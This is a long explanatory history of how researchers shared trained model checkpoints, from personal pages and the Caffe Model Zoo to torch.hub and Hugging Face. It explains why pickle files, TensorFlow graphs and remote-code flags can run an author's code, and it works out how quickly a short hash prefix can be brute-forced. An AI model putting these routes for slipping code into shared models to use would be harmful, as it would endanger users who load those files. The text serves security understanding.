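# How machine learning researchers shared trained models, from model zoos to Hugging Face, and why loading them seemed safe

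## What is a checkpoint, and what happens when it is loaded?

A checkpoint is a file, or set of files, that stores a machine learning model's trained state so that someone can load it again. A model is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers, called its weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights, usually over many passes through a collection of examples, until the program's outputs fit those examples well enough. Training can be expensive, so researchers save the result and often share copies with other people, who can then use the model or train it further without repeating the work.

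Since about 2012, researchers have shared checkpoints through links on personal web pages, "model zoos" (collections of trained models for users of one software framework), and hubs such as Hugging Face, where many people publish and download models through a common interface. Some checkpoints contain only numbers, but others contain a small program that runs as soon as the receiver loads the file. The receiver often can't tell from the file's name that it contains a program.

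### Weights, architecture code and configuration

Suppose a classifier takes a grayscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, which makes 784 input values, and sorts it into one of 10 classes, such as the digits 0 to 9. The simplest model of this sort computes ten scores,

*s* = *Wx* + *b*,

where *x* is the list of 784 pixel values, *W* is a table with 10 rows and 784 columns, and *b* is a list of 10 numbers. The highest score gives the answer. *W* contains 7,840 numbers and *b* another 10, so training has to settle 7,850 numbers in all. At 4 bytes each they take up 31,400 bytes.

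Those 31,400 bytes do not include the formula, so a user also needs the architecture code, the program that uses the weights to compute an output. Here it is one line of multiplication and addition; in a large language model it can run to thousands of lines. The user also needs the configuration, a short list of settings from which the code builds a model of the right kind and size. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious models, lists the framework, the class of architecture and the hyperparameters (choices the researcher makes before training, such as the number of layers) among the settings in a configuration file. The user needs all three parts, because code and configuration alone give an untrained model that guesses at random, and weights alone do not show which numbers to multiply by what.

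PyTorch, one of the most widely used frameworks, keeps a model's code separate from its weights. Its official tutorial, *Saving and Loading Models* (Inkawhich, 2018), recommends saving a `state_dict`, a dictionary that pairs the name of each layer with its tensors (arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions). To use the file, the receiver defines the model class in Python, creates a model from it, and then loads the saved numbers into that model. A checkpoint for resuming training also holds the state of the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights), the number of passes completed over the training data and the latest training error, and is often two to three times as large as the model alone.

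The architecture code is no obstacle for the little classifier, because every framework includes that kind of layer, but novel designs are harder. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* that a configuration file could fully describe early networks, which consisted of standard layers, but that a researcher who invents, say, a new way for a language model to keep track of word order must publish Python code along with the weights. Otherwise every user would have to rebuild the architecture by hand. Research itself therefore creates the need to ship code, especially for the newest models, which are often the ones other researchers most want to try.

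### Three acts behind one command

Saving a model means serializing it, or turning objects in memory into a file. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) defines the reverse, deserialization, as restoring a model from its stored representation. In ordinary speech, "downloading a model" can cover everything from the first click to the first prediction, so it helps to distinguish three steps.

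Transferring a checkpoint copies its bytes from one disk to another. The copying software does not need to interpret those bytes as instructions, so the checkpoint does nothing while it sits in a folder.

Loading a checkpoint can run instructions written by the file's author, depending on the format and the loading software. If the format allows only arrays of numbers, the loader just copies them into memory. But a file in pickle, Python's built-in serialization format, contains a list of instructions that the loader follows.

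The code that came with the file is typically a set of Python modules in the same repository as the weights. Running it always executes the author's instructions, by design.

A single command can perform all three. When a user calls `from_pretrained`, a function in Hugging Face's transformers library, the library downloads several files, which can include Python modules. If the user has set a remote code flag, such as `trust_remote_code=True`, the library also imports and runs those modules with the same privileges as any other Python process on the machine. Siddiq and colleagues rightly treat this as a separate problem from pickle, because a repository can store its weights in the most restrictive format available and still contain a Python module that deletes the user's files.

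A harmful pickle file runs its instructions during deserialization, before the user has given the model any input, so a person who loads a checkpoint only to inspect it has already run those instructions. Other attacks take effect later, and Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, divide a model's use into loading, inference (computing predictions) and training, and warn that harmful behavior can appear in each of them.

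### The classifier as data and as instructions

How much does a file have to record if it is to hold the classifier's numbers and nothing else? Raw bytes are ambiguous. The same 31,400 bytes could be 7,850 numbers of 4 bytes or 15,700 numbers of 2 bytes, and 7,840 numbers could form a table of 10 rows or of 784. So for each tensor the file needs a name, a number type, a shape, and the position of its bytes. Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face released in 2022, records just these things. The classifier is the sample case in mmapped.blog's *Transposing tensor files* (2024), where the entries are as follows:

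| Name | Type | Shape | Position in the data section |
|---|---|---|---|
| fc.weight | 32-bit floating point | 10 × 784 | bytes 0 to 31,360 |
| fc.bias | 32-bit floating point | 10 | bytes 31,360 to 31,400 |

According to the safetensors format description, a file begins with 8 bytes that give the length of a header. The header comes next, written in JSON, a common text notation for structured data, and the raw numbers follow it. A loader reads the length and the header, then copies each stretch of bytes into an array of the stated type and shape. It can check that the sizes match. For example, a 10 × 784 array of 4-byte numbers should take up 31,360 bytes. The format has no place for a command to the computer, though an author can still put wrong or misleading numbers in the file, which will make the model give bad answers.

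A pickle file works differently. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PICKLEBALL*, describe it as a program: a sequence of small instructions, called opcodes, for a simple virtual machine inside Python. The machine keeps a stack of objects under construction and hands back whatever lies on top when it reaches the end. For the classifier, an honest pickle program would amount to something like this, in simplified form:

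1. Make an empty dictionary.
2. Find the function with a certain name, one that rebuilds tensors.
3. Call it with these arguments: the first block of numbers, shape 10 × 784.
4. Put the result in the dictionary under the name "fc.weight".
5. Do the same for "fc.bias", with the second block and shape 10.
6. Stop and return the dictionary.

The second and third steps carry the risk. According to its documentation, Python's *pickle* format stores functions by name, without their code. The loader imports the named function from the software on the receiver's computer, and the program in the file then calls it with arguments that are also in the file. By default the loader accepts any name. A file of weights should call only functions that rebuild tensors, but it can also call functions in the Python installation that start other programs or execute text as code. An attacker who writes the file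 can choose these functions without exploiting a flaw in pickle, because the format also rebuilds harmless objects by calling named functions.

Pickle is convenient because it can represent almost any Python object, and a class can specify the function that rebuilds its objects. A researcher can therefore save an elaborate model with one call, without thinking about its layout. Python's developers deliberately left the code of classes out of pickle files so that programmers could fix a bug in a class and still load objects saved with the older version.

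PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026) explains that, since version 1.6, PyTorch has saved files as ZIP archives in which a small file called `data.pkl` holds the pickled object and a folder called `data` holds the raw numbers. For the classifier, the folder would contain the same 31,400 bytes as the safetensors file. Only `data.pkl` can run code when the checkpoint is loaded. A `state_dict` is pickled just as a whole model is, so a researcher who followed the tutorial's advice and shared "just the weights" was still sharing a pickle program. The tutorial gave that advice because it made restoring the model later more flexible, not for security.

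Pickle is still in use, although newer formats exist. *DITTO* (Qin, Li et al., 2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found files that require pickle in 929 of them (9.3%).

### Two distinctions between formats

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) classifies the main frameworks' formats by content and by representation. A self-contained format includes everything needed to restore a model with a single loading command, while a non-self-contained format stores only part of the model, usually the weights, and the user must supply the model's definition. A format is code-based if it serializes the program's objects directly, as pickle does, and data-based if it describes the model in a declarative notation such as JSON.

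Besides PyTorch, the table below covers Keras, a high-level interface for building neural networks; Google's TensorFlow framework and its SavedModel format; and ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks.

| Format | Representation | Self-contained? | What loading can execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, unrestricted loading | Code-based (pickle) | Yes, though the user must already have the code of any custom class | Any function the file names |
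| PyTorch, weights-only loading | Code-based (pickle, with a restricted loader) | No | A short list of approved functions |
| Keras, `.keras` file | Data-based (JSON), but able to hold embedded Python code | Yes | The embedded code, if the user turns "safe mode" off |
| Keras, weights only | Data-based (HDF5, a format for arrays) | No | Nothing by design; the model's code comes separately |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | Data-based (a graph of operations plus raw numbers) | Yes | Effectively anything |
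| ONNX | Data-based (a graph of operations plus numbers) | Yes | Predefined mathematical operators |

A data-based format can still be unsafe, as the SavedModel row shows. The file contains no Python, only a graph that describes which operations to perform and in which order. But TensorFlow's operations are powerful enough that its developers advise users to assume that an untrusted graph can execute arbitrary code. Digregorio and colleagues found a related problem in Keras, whose loader would look up names from the JSON description and call the Python functions behind them. This gave a data file much of the power of a pickle.

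Researchers disagree about how safe ONNX is. Casey and colleagues list it among the formats that let an attacker inject code. Digregorio and colleagues consider arbitrary code execution unlikely, because an ONNX graph can use only a limited set of operators unless someone extends it with outside libraries. Kellas and colleagues say that some of its operations can be abused in particular settings, but they know of no real attack. The most useful principle here seems to be theirs, that a format's security depends on how much its operations can express. Whether a file looks like code or data is a poor guide to that.

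Distributing weights separately keeps the author's code out of the weights file, but the user still needs the architecture code, which for a novel model usually comes from the same author. PyTorch's *Security Policy* advises distributing weights and Python code independently and being careful about who wrote the code. Even a checkpoint that contains only numbers and strings can do harm, depending on how a program uses them. TensorFlow's developers give the example of a program that builds a file path from a string stored in a checkpoint, so that whoever wrote the checkpoint can change which files the program reads or writes.

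### An old warning

Much of this was public knowledge before hubs existed. Python's developers warned programmers in the documentation for Python 3.1, from 2009, never to unpickle data from an untrusted source. Machine learning frameworks warned their users less consistently. The security policy in PyTorch 1.13.1, from late 2022, was *Reporting Security Issues*, a seven-line notice about how to report a vulnerability. By version 2.6, the policy also included a statement that PyTorch models are programs.

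In April 2024 the CERT Coordination Center, a US center that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, warned that some of the growing community of model users might wrongly assume that a model opened with a trusted library would run only that library's code (*Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models*, 2024). Researchers who downloaded checkpoints from personal pages and public hubs generally knew that the files came from strangers, and many of them wrote software for a living. Why did they so rarely treat a checkpoint as a program?

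## How did researchers share trained models before there were hubs?

From about 2012 to 2014, researchers mostly shared trained models through links on their own web pages. People usually found these links through a paper, so they knew the author's name and university. Many of the files also contained only numbers. Neither was true of every release, but both help explain why few people thought of a checkpoint as a program. By late 2014, users of Caffe, a framework from the University of California, Berkeley, were gathering many of these links into a model zoo with a standard readme and a simple check on the downloaded file.

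### Files on personal and laboratory pages

DeCAF, an image-recognition network from Berkeley, is an early example. Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2014) released its code and all its parameters so that other vision researchers could experiment with them. The code was in a GitHub repository that dates from October 2013, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. The parameters were in a compressed archive, alongside a metadata file, on the personal page of Yangqing Jia, then a graduate student at Berkeley.

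Other people's software soon depended on that page. According to the documentation of nolearn, a Python library with a wrapper for DeCAF, users had to install DeCAF by hand, accept its license and download the archive from Jia's homepage. If the two files were missing, nolearn stopped with an error message that included the page's address. DeCAF was useful enough to justify this trouble. In nolearn's own example, a simple classifier that used DeCAF's output learned to tell cats from dogs with around 94% accuracy from only 100 labeled pictures.

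OverFeat, from New York University, was a bigger package. Mathieu, Sermanet and LeCun put an archive on a laboratory web page, with C++ source code and compiled programs for Linux and Mac OS. The weights were too large to include, so a script called `download_weights.py` fetched them separately. The team withheld the training code and supplied an experimental version for graphics processors (GPUs) as a compiled program without source, so users of that version knowingly ran a program they could not read. People still used OverFeat. By March 2014, *CNN Features off-the-shelf* (2014) had reported strong results with its features on a dataset of object attributes, a task the network had not been trained for.

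Researchers in language processing shared word vectors, which represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words with related meanings. The *word2vec* project, which Google researchers opened on the Google Code site in July 2013, offered 300 numbers for each of 3 million words and phrases, or 3.6 gigabytes at 4 bytes per number. The project page said the training data was part of a Google News dataset of about 100 billion words, but it gave neither a hash for the file nor the method used to train these vectors. Cultural Cartography, a later project that repackaged them, notes that the accompanying paper seems to imply one training method, while an online discussion group post by Tomas Mikolov, the lead author, describes another.

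The links also tended to break. In a forum thread called *Word2Vec Datasets*, one user complained of dead links, and another explained that the vectors were in the author's Google Drive and recommended a copy on a different project's server. Anyone who downloaded that copy had to trust the people who made it, because there was no official hash to check it against.

Stanford NLP, the university's language-processing group, did better with GloVe, a rival set of vectors first released in August 2014. The group added new vectors to the GloVe page as recently as July 2025, and the page lists the source and size of the text behind each file. The files are zip archives on a Stanford server. The *GloVe* readme explains that they contain plain text, so a program that loads them only has to read words and numbers. Of the four releases, GloVe came closest to being pure data.

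### Three toolkits out of six

Such releases were still far from universal. *Caffe* (Jia, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2014) compared six toolkits from recent publications on convolutional networks, which had come to dominate image recognition, and only three of the six offered pretrained models.

| Toolkit | Main language | Could users train new models? | Did it offer pretrained models? |
|---|---|---|---|
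| Caffe | C++ | Yes | Yes |
| cuda-convnet | C++ | Yes | No |
| Decaf | Python | Yes | Yes |
| OverFeat | Lua | No | Yes |
| Theano/Pylearn2 | Python | Yes | No |
| Torch7 | Lua | Yes | No |

Berkeley researchers wrote the comparison and had built two of the three toolkits with a "yes" in the last column, so it is not neutral. They also called their list incomplete. But cuda-convnet came without trained weights, even though its author, Alex Krizhevsky, had led the work on AlexNet. That network won the 2012 ImageNet competition, a contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, and drew much of the field to deep learning. Anyone who wanted a trained AlexNet had to train one or find somebody who had. Jia and colleagues wrote that replicating a published result could take months of work. Caffe therefore came with "reference models", including Berkeley's own replication of AlexNet, which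 users could run at once or adapt to a new task.

### How the Caffe Model Zoo worked

BAIR, the Berkeley laboratory behind Caffe, trained a few models itself and invited users to contribute others. An author who wanted to publish a model went through roughly these steps:

1. Put the files that define the network and its training settings in a folder, along with a readme.
2. Upload the weights, a single file ending in `.caffemodel`, to any web server.
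3. Write the address of the weights and their SHA-1 hash at the top of the readme.
4. Run a script, `upload_model_to_gist.sh`, which copied everything except the weights to a GitHub Gist (a small public page for text files) and printed the Gist's ID.
5. Add the model to a wiki page that anyone could edit.

Authors could host their weights wherever they liked. BAIR used its own server, but noted that Dropbox, a consumer file-storage service, "also works fine" and explained how to adjust the link. An early copy of the documentation for Caffe's *model zoo* listed the Caffe version, the license and information about the training data as details to include, but marked the address and hash of the weights as optional. Authors could also put "other helpful scripts" in a model's folder.

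Downloading a model took two commands. The first ran Caffe's *download_model_from_gist.sh*, which fetched the Gist from GitHub and unpacked it without checking a hash. The second ran *download_model_binary.py*, which downloaded the weights from the address in the readme and compared their SHA-1 hash with the one listed there. In a version from 2018, this script would not start if the readme had no hash, so an author could follow the early written rules and still produce an entry that the script rejected. If the hashes differed, the script left the mismatched file in the folder and printed a message that the model "did not download correctly" and that the user should run the script again. The message suggests that its writers were thinking more of broken connections than of attackers.

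The same script read the top of the readme with `yaml.load`, a function from PyYAML, a Python library for reading YAML, a text format often used for settings. Before PyYAML 5.1, released in 2019, that function could by default call Python functions named in the text, much as pickle does. A hostile author could therefore have hidden an attack in the readme that would run before the script downloaded any weights.

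The wiki page, Caffe's *Model Zoo*, grew to more than 40 headings, on subjects including flower recognition, yeast cells and satellite images. Some entries had a Gist, and others linked to a laboratory page, a Google Drive folder or a GitHub repository. Two models that described videos in words did not run in any current version of Caffe because they needed changes that the maintainers had not yet accepted, so their entries linked to modified copies of Caffe on the contributors' own GitHub accounts. To use these models, a person had to compile and run a stranger's version of the entire framework, which could do at least as much as a malicious pickle file.

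### Two entries compared

The zoo included Berkeley's AlexNet and the 16-layer network from Oxford's Visual Geometry Group (VGG). The AlexNet readme comes from BAIR. Karen Simonyan of the Oxford group posted the VGG readme under the username ksimonyan, in *ILSVRC-2014 model (VGG team) with 16 weight layers*.

| | Berkeley AlexNet | Oxford VGG, 16 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Address of the weights | Plain HTTP link to a Berkeley server | Plain HTTP link to an Oxford server |
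| SHA-1 hash | Yes, beginning 9116a64c | None |
| Software used in training | An exact version of Caffe | "A custom Caffe-based framework" |
| Who made it | Evan Shelhamer, named as the trainer | The VGG team, through a link to its paper |
| Reported result | 80.2% top-5 accuracy | 7.5% top-5 error |
| License | Unrestricted use | A link to another page |

(A "top-5" answer counts as correct if the right category is among the model's five best guesses.)

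Plain HTTP does not encrypt a download or prove which server sent it, so someone who controlled part of the network between Oxford and the user could have replaced the file on the way. The hash published with the Berkeley model would have exposed such a replacement. VGG also published its 19-layer network with an HTTP link and no hash. The entry for *Vanilla CNN Model*, a face-analysis network from another outside contributor, does include a SHA-1 hash.

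The comments under the Oxford Gist show some of what users worried about. One user could not get Caffe to read the 16-layer file. A hash would have shown at once whether the download was damaged. Another asked why the Gist and the group's website stated different licenses for the same file, and in 2018 a third reported a broken link. When someone asked how to get rid of a warning about the size of the 19-layer file, the reply was to raise the limit in the code. That limit is a safety measure in the file-reading library, but this file really was that big.

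Users also tested the model. In March 2015 Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, posted a configuration file he had written for the network and reported a top-5 error of 11.5%, compared with the published 7.5%. Others got similar numbers, and one pointed out that the Oxford team had run the network on each image at several sizes. Such tests probably would have caught a corrupted or mislabeled file, but they could not have caught one that gave the right answers and also did something else.

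### What a hash proves

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value. SHA-1 gives 160 bits, usually written as 40 characters, and a change of even one bit in the file almost always gives a completely different value. Suppose a readme contains an address *u* and a hash *s*. The script downloads a file *f* from *u* and accepts it only if

SHA-1(*f*) = *s*.

Checking the hash catches incomplete downloads and files that have decayed on a disk. It can also catch deliberate replacement if the attacker can change the file but not the hash, so it helps to keep the two apart. The readme for Berkeley's AlexNet came with Caffe's source code, while the weights came from a separate server. An intruder on that server could have swapped the weights but could not have altered the hash already on a user's disk.

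The protection was weaker for models from the wiki. Anyone could edit the page and point an entry to a new Gist containing the address and hash of a different file. A Gist's author could also change the address and hash at any time, because the download script used the latest version. In either case, the hash check would have passed and the user would not have known that anything had changed.

A matching hash shows only that the user has the file that the readme's writer intended. A malicious writer can list the hash of a malicious file, and it will match. To find out who wrote the readme, the user needs something else, such as a digital signature, and even that identifies the signer without showing that the signer is honest.

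In 2017, researchers from Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. A dishonest author could in principle use such a pair to show reviewers one file and give users the other. The more realistic danger for Caffe's users was that an outsider would replace someone else's published file, and it is much harder to forge a file that matches an existing hash.

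### What maintainers checked

Nobody had to approve a new entry on Caffe's wiki, though not all contributors realized this. In November 2014 a researcher asked the moderators of Caffe's discussion group whether they would like a model he had adapted to a set of small images. Levi (2014), in *Contributing a new model to the Model Zoo*, gave its accuracy as 92.61% and worried that it might not be interesting enough. No moderator answered in the thread. The only reply came from a user who wanted to know how to train a model. (The wiki did later include other networks by Levi, which estimate age and gender from photographs.)

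MXNet, another framework, had stricter rules. Contributors had to submit a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers can review before accepting it. The pull request had to include a log, the model definition, the parameter file and a readme. The readme had to give the model's location, step-by-step instructions for using it and citations for the relevant papers, and confirm that the model reached the accuracy published in the original paper. This was a serious check for the problem researchers knew best, replications that performed worse than the original. The rules did not require maintainers to inspect the file for anything harmful or confirm who had trained the model.

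That second omission mattered because the person who supplied a file often hadn't invented the model. MXNet's list credits the VGG networks to Simonyan's paper but names a different contributor for the weights. Berkeley's AlexNet was a replication, and one network on Caffe's wiki was converted from a file made for MXNet. Users could tell from a famous paper's name on a list which design to expect, but very little about who had produced the weights.

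The *Model Zoo Overview* for Caffe2, Caffe's successor, asked authors to submit models through GitHub and said they would be listed after "a community evaluation", but did not specify what the community would evaluate. It also described a command that downloaded a model and installed it as a Python module. It told users who had trouble with the command to retry it with `sudo`, which runs a program with administrator rights, though few security engineers would recommend doing that with a file from a public collection.

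Berkeley's maintainers had thought about what could go wrong with a shared model, but the risk they discussed at some length was legal. In its license, BAIR notes that the training images might be under copyright. It argues that this should not restrict the release of the weights, since they contain none of the original pictures, and appeals to the university's mission of spreading knowledge.

### Protocol Buffers and pickle

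Caffe's file format gave its users one strong protection. Jia and colleagues saved models as Protocol Buffers, a Google format for structured data. The loader on the receiver's computer already has a list of the fields a file may contain, such as a layer's name, type and numbers, and the kind of value each field takes. It reads the file and fills in those fields. Unlike a pickle file, a `.caffemodel` file has no instruction that makes the loader call a function chosen by the file's author. An attacker would have to find a bug in the loader, or persuade the user to run other code that came with the model.

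Jia and colleagues said they chose this format because its files were small and quick to write, it had a matching version that people could read, and it worked from both C++ and Python. They did not mention security among their reasons. Caffe's weights were fairly safe to load as a side effect of good engineering, and researchers who got used to downloading Caffe models had little reason to notice that the safety depended on the format.

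Other projects shared models the same way but in a riskier format, the pickle file. Lasagne, a Python library built on Theano, distributed its collection of pretrained networks as pickle files. Nengo's *ImageNet ILSVRC-2012 classifier with a spiking CNN*, an example from a project that simulates brain-like networks, tells the user to download `ilsvrc2012-lif-48.pkl` by hand from figshare, a site for research data, and put it in the same folder as the example. The code then imports a function named `load_model_pickle`.

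Lasagne's collection included the 16-layer Oxford network, stored as `vgg16.pkl`. A researcher who had used the network in Caffe and then switched to Lasagne would have downloaded essentially the same weights again, but in a file that could run code.

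## How did torch.hub and other loaders reduce downloading to one line of code?

In about 2016, machine learning libraries began to download weights for their users. A researcher who wanted the 16-layer Oxford network in Keras could write `VGG16(weights='imagenet')`, and the library would download the file and load the weights into the model. Caffe's users had run a separate download script, with a readme in the same folder. Keras downloaded the weights inside the function that builds the model, so users didn't have to look at a file and decide whether to open it. PyTorch's developers went further in 2019 with torch.hub, which also downloads the architecture code and runs it.

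### Weights chosen by the library's developers

Keras Applications, the collection that includes the Oxford network, already worked this way in version 1.1.0 of the library, from 2016. According to the documentation, weights download automatically to `~/.keras/models/` when a user creates a model. The current documentation describes this in the same two sentences. Many of the weights came from François Chollet, who created Keras. He first published VGG16, VGG19 and ResNet50 in *Releases*, and later added Inception, Xception, a music tagger and several others.

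This was fairly safe. The architecture code was part of Keras, which the user had already installed, and the weights were arrays of numbers in HDF5 files. Keras users were already running its developers' code, so using weights those developers had chosen added little risk.

torchvision, PyTorch's library for images, offered the same convenience through an option, `pretrained=True`. When PyTorch (2019) announced version 0.3 in May of that year, it advertised "convenient access to common datasets and models". These weights were pickle files, which can run code, but they came from the developers of the framework itself.

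Torchvision's `pretrained=` option could only be true or false, so code that used it didn't specify which set of weights to load. In May 2022, a maintainer asked on PyTorch's issue tracker for all torchvision calls on PyTorch Hub to switch to `weights=`, a new option that can name a particular set. Users can still write `DEFAULT` to let torchvision's developers choose.

### TensorFlow Hub and its move to Kaggle

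Google opened TensorFlow Hub to its own and other publishers' models. Gordon (2018), in *Introducing TensorFlow Hub*, compared it to a library of shared code. Each model came as a module, a piece of a TensorFlow graph with its weights. Programmers loaded a module by passing its web address to `hub.Module`. One of Gordon's examples was NASNet, an image network that had taken thousands of GPU-hours to train. Because the address ended in a version number and Google hosted the file, Gordon told readers they could rely on the module not changing during an experiment.

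Near the end of the post, after three code examples, Gordon reminded readers that modules "contain runnable code" and told them to use only modules from a trusted source. This was a clear and early warning, but he did not explain how to judge a source. Earlier in the post, he recommended modules partly because people could use them "with little or no knowledge" of their internals.

In March 2023, TensorFlow (2023) showed users how to load a model from Kaggle, Google's data science site, by putting a Kaggle address into the same kind of call. The example was a classifier for bird sounds. *TFHub + Kaggle integration* reported that more than 2,300 models were available on Kaggle. That November, TensorFlow began redirecting links from the old site to Kaggle.

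According to the project's readme, programs with old addresses did not need rewriting, but TensorFlow had deleted the models that nobody migrated by March 18, 2024. The deleted models included several from Nvidia and an image model from iNaturalist, a project for recording wildlife. A line of code from 2018 could therefore download from a different service without its author changing it, or fail to find the model.

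### "A single command" for reproducible research

PyTorch's developers presented PyTorch Hub, the service behind torch.hub, as a way to make research easier to reproduce. In *Towards Reproducible Research with PyTorch Hub*, published on June 10, 2019, PyTorch (2019) wrote that many machine learning papers were difficult or impossible to reproduce. Even when researchers released code and a trained model, other people had to work out several steps themselves. With PyTorch Hub they would need "a single command" and would not have to install a package. Meta AI's *How the AI community can get serious about reproducibility* also described PyTorch Hub as a building block for reproducibility, in a year when a major conference was running its second challenge to replicate submitted papers.

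Reproducing a result requires the original code and weights, but PyTorch's team also wanted users to have the latest ones. The announcement recommended the option `force_reload=True`, which discards the saved copy and downloads "the freshest available models". Model owners could then fix bugs without repeatedly releasing new packages. The team acknowledged that users also need stability, and noted that some owners served their models from a separate branch (a named line of development within a repository). This keeps the models stable only if the owner doesn't change the branch.

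Owners who wanted their models listed on PyTorch Hub's web page had to submit a pull request, and the team might ask for improvements or reject a low-quality model. The team did not welcome models trained on private data. It also planned to let users vote models up or down. Owners had to host the weights themselves, in their "favorite cloud storage" or on GitHub if the files were small enough.

All these rules were about quality and openness. The announcement contained no warning that the single command would run the repository owner's code on the user's computer. The rules also applied only to repositories listed on the web page. As Digregorio and colleagues point out, the loading function accepts any public GitHub repository, whether or not PyTorch's team has listed it.

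### What happens inside `torch.hub.load`

Suppose a user runs `torch.hub.load('pytorch/vision', 'resnet18', pretrained=True)`. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.hub*, in a version from after 2022, goes through roughly these steps:

1. Split `pytorch/vision` into an owner and a repository. If the user has not named a branch or tag (a label for a particular version), choose the branch `main`, or `master` if there is no `main`.
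2. Check whether the repository counts as trusted.
3. Look for a copy in a cache folder on the user's disk and use it if there is one, unless the user has asked for a reload.
4. Otherwise, download the whole repository from GitHub as a ZIP file and unpack it.
5. Import `hubconf.py`, a Python file in which the owner lists the available models. Importing a Python file executes it.
6. Find the function called `resnet18` in that file, known as an entry point, and call it with the user's remaining arguments.

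The entry point then builds the model and usually downloads the weights from another address, which the user does not see. In the announcement's more complicated example, from Hugging Face, the entry point for the language model BERT used the company's own `from_pretrained` function to do this and needed five Python packages.

A repository owner's code can run before the user has chosen a model. Two companion functions, `torch.hub.list` and `torch.hub.help`, show what a repository offers and how to use it, and both import `hubconf.py` to get this information. Importing the file executes it, so even a cautious user who only wants to read the help text runs the owner's code.

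PyTorch does not compare the ZIP file with a known hash, but before downloading, it checks that the requested version belongs to a branch or tag of the named repository. Anyone can make a fork (a copy of someone else's repository) on GitHub, and GitHub will often serve a commit (a saved version) from the fork through the original's address. Without the check, an attacker could offer a command that names a respected repository but fetches the attacker's code.

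This check makes it harder to request one exact version of the code. A commit's identifier is a hash of its contents, so naming a commit would be the natural way to get the same code every time. But unless the user turns the check off, PyTorch accepts a commit only if it is the latest on some branch or has a tag. PyTorch's current documentation, *torch.hub* (2025), tells owners that a published model "can't be a random commit". An owner can move a branch or tag to different code, so two people who run the same line a month apart may get different programs.

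The four loaders ask for different amounts of trust:

| Loader | What the user types | Where the architecture code comes from | What loading the weights can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras Applications | The name of a model | The installed library | Nothing by design |
| torchvision | The name of a model, plus an option | The installed library | Any function the pickle file names |
| TensorFlow Hub | A web address | The downloaded module | Effectively anything, through the graph |
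| torch.hub | A repository and an entry point | The downloaded repository | Usually any function the pickle file names, after the owner's code has already run |

Siddiq and colleagues found that all 26 repositories listed on PyTorch Hub needed custom code to load their models, compared with 1.74% of those on Hugging Face. Bandit, a tool that searches Python code for risky patterns, flagged 12 of the 26, most often for code that could let an attacker run operating-system commands. Such patterns are often harmless, and CodeQL, which analyzes code in more depth, reported nothing for these repositories. Still, a user who approved of the weights also had to accept a fair amount of ordinary, unreviewed research code.

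### Eight digits in a filename

PyTorch lets the owner of a weights file publish part of its SHA-256 hash in the filename. The name ends with a hyphen and the first eight or more digits of the hash, as in `resnet18-5c106cde.pth`. If the user turns on `check_hash`, PyTorch computes the hash of the downloaded file and compares its first digits with those in the name. If they differ, PyTorch stops with an error and deletes the file.

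A full SHA-256 hash has 256 bits, or 64 hexadecimal digits. Each digit stands for 4 bits, so eight digits give 32 bits and

2³² = 4,294,967,296

possible values. A download damaged by accident has about one chance in 4.3 billion of matching, which is more than good enough for that purpose.

An attacker can keep trying until a file matches. Starting with a malicious file, the attacker changes a few unimportant bytes near the end, computes the hash again and looks at the first eight digits. On average this takes 2³² attempts. At ten million attempts per second, a rate within reach of an ordinary desktop computer, it takes

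2³² ÷ 10⁷ ≈ 430 seconds,

or about seven minutes. Sixteen digits would take the same computer some 58,000 years. The convention allows longer prefixes, but the documentation's own examples use eight digits.

PyTorch leaves `check_hash` off by default. A sample entry point in the documentation downloads `resnet18-5c106cde.pth` without turning it on, so the digits in the filename only make the name distinctive. If the file is already in the cache, PyTorch loads it straight away. The download function uses unrestricted pickle by default, although PyTorch recommends the safer `weights_only=True` for untrusted sources.

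The protection also depends on where the expected digits come from. torchvision's addresses are part of the installed library, so an intruder who replaced a file on the server would still have to match the digits on the user's disk. With torch.hub, the address is usually in the repository that PyTorch has just downloaded, so a dishonest owner can write digits that match any file. Corgea, a security company, described the same weakness in a loader for ONNX models. The loader compared each download with a list of hashes from the model's own repository, so an attacker could supply hashes that matched a malicious file. Setting `silent=True` also skipped the question about whether to trust the repository. ONNX's developers have since removed the feature.

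### How `trust_repo` became a question

For torch.hub's first three years, `torch.hub.load` did not ask users whether they trusted a repository. After someone raised this in GitHub issue 71205, PyTorch's *torch.hub security improvement* added a `trust_repo` setting, a counterpart to Hugging Face's `trust_remote_code`. The setting appeared in version 1.12, in June 2022.

With `trust_repo=False`, PyTorch asks the user to confirm before downloading a repository. With `True`, it adds the repository to a list of trusted ones and proceeds without asking. With `"check"`, it asks only about repositories not already on that list. By default, however, PyTorch displayed a warning that began, "You are about to download and run code from an untrusted repository," then downloaded the repository and ran its code without waiting for confirmation.

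Many users would not have seen the warning. PyTorch automatically trusted four GitHub organizations, including its own and Facebook's research group. It also trusted any repository already in the cache, "to minimize friction" when introducing the setting, according to a comment in its code. Because the first download put the repository in the cache, the warning generally appeared only once for each branch, even if the user later forced a reload and got new code. A formatting mistake also made the warning print the placeholder `{calling_fn}` where it should have named the function to call.

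The developers planned to make `"check"` the default in version 2.0, but the documentation for version 2.2 still listed the old default, next to the promise to remove it in 2.0. PyTorch (2026) announced version 2.11, which made the change, on March 23, 2026, nearly four years after the first warning. The release notes listed it among changes that could break existing programs. That risk probably helps explain the delay, since a program running unattended on a server cannot answer the prompt.

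There is little sign that users were asking for the safer default. Siddiq and colleagues collected 23 discussions from PyTorch's forums while searching for concerns about trust settings, and judged none of them relevant. They also found that PyTorch Hub listed no new repositories between October 2022 and September 2025, so the official collection had stopped growing well before the default changed. This does not measure how much researchers used torch.hub, because they could still load unlisted repositories.

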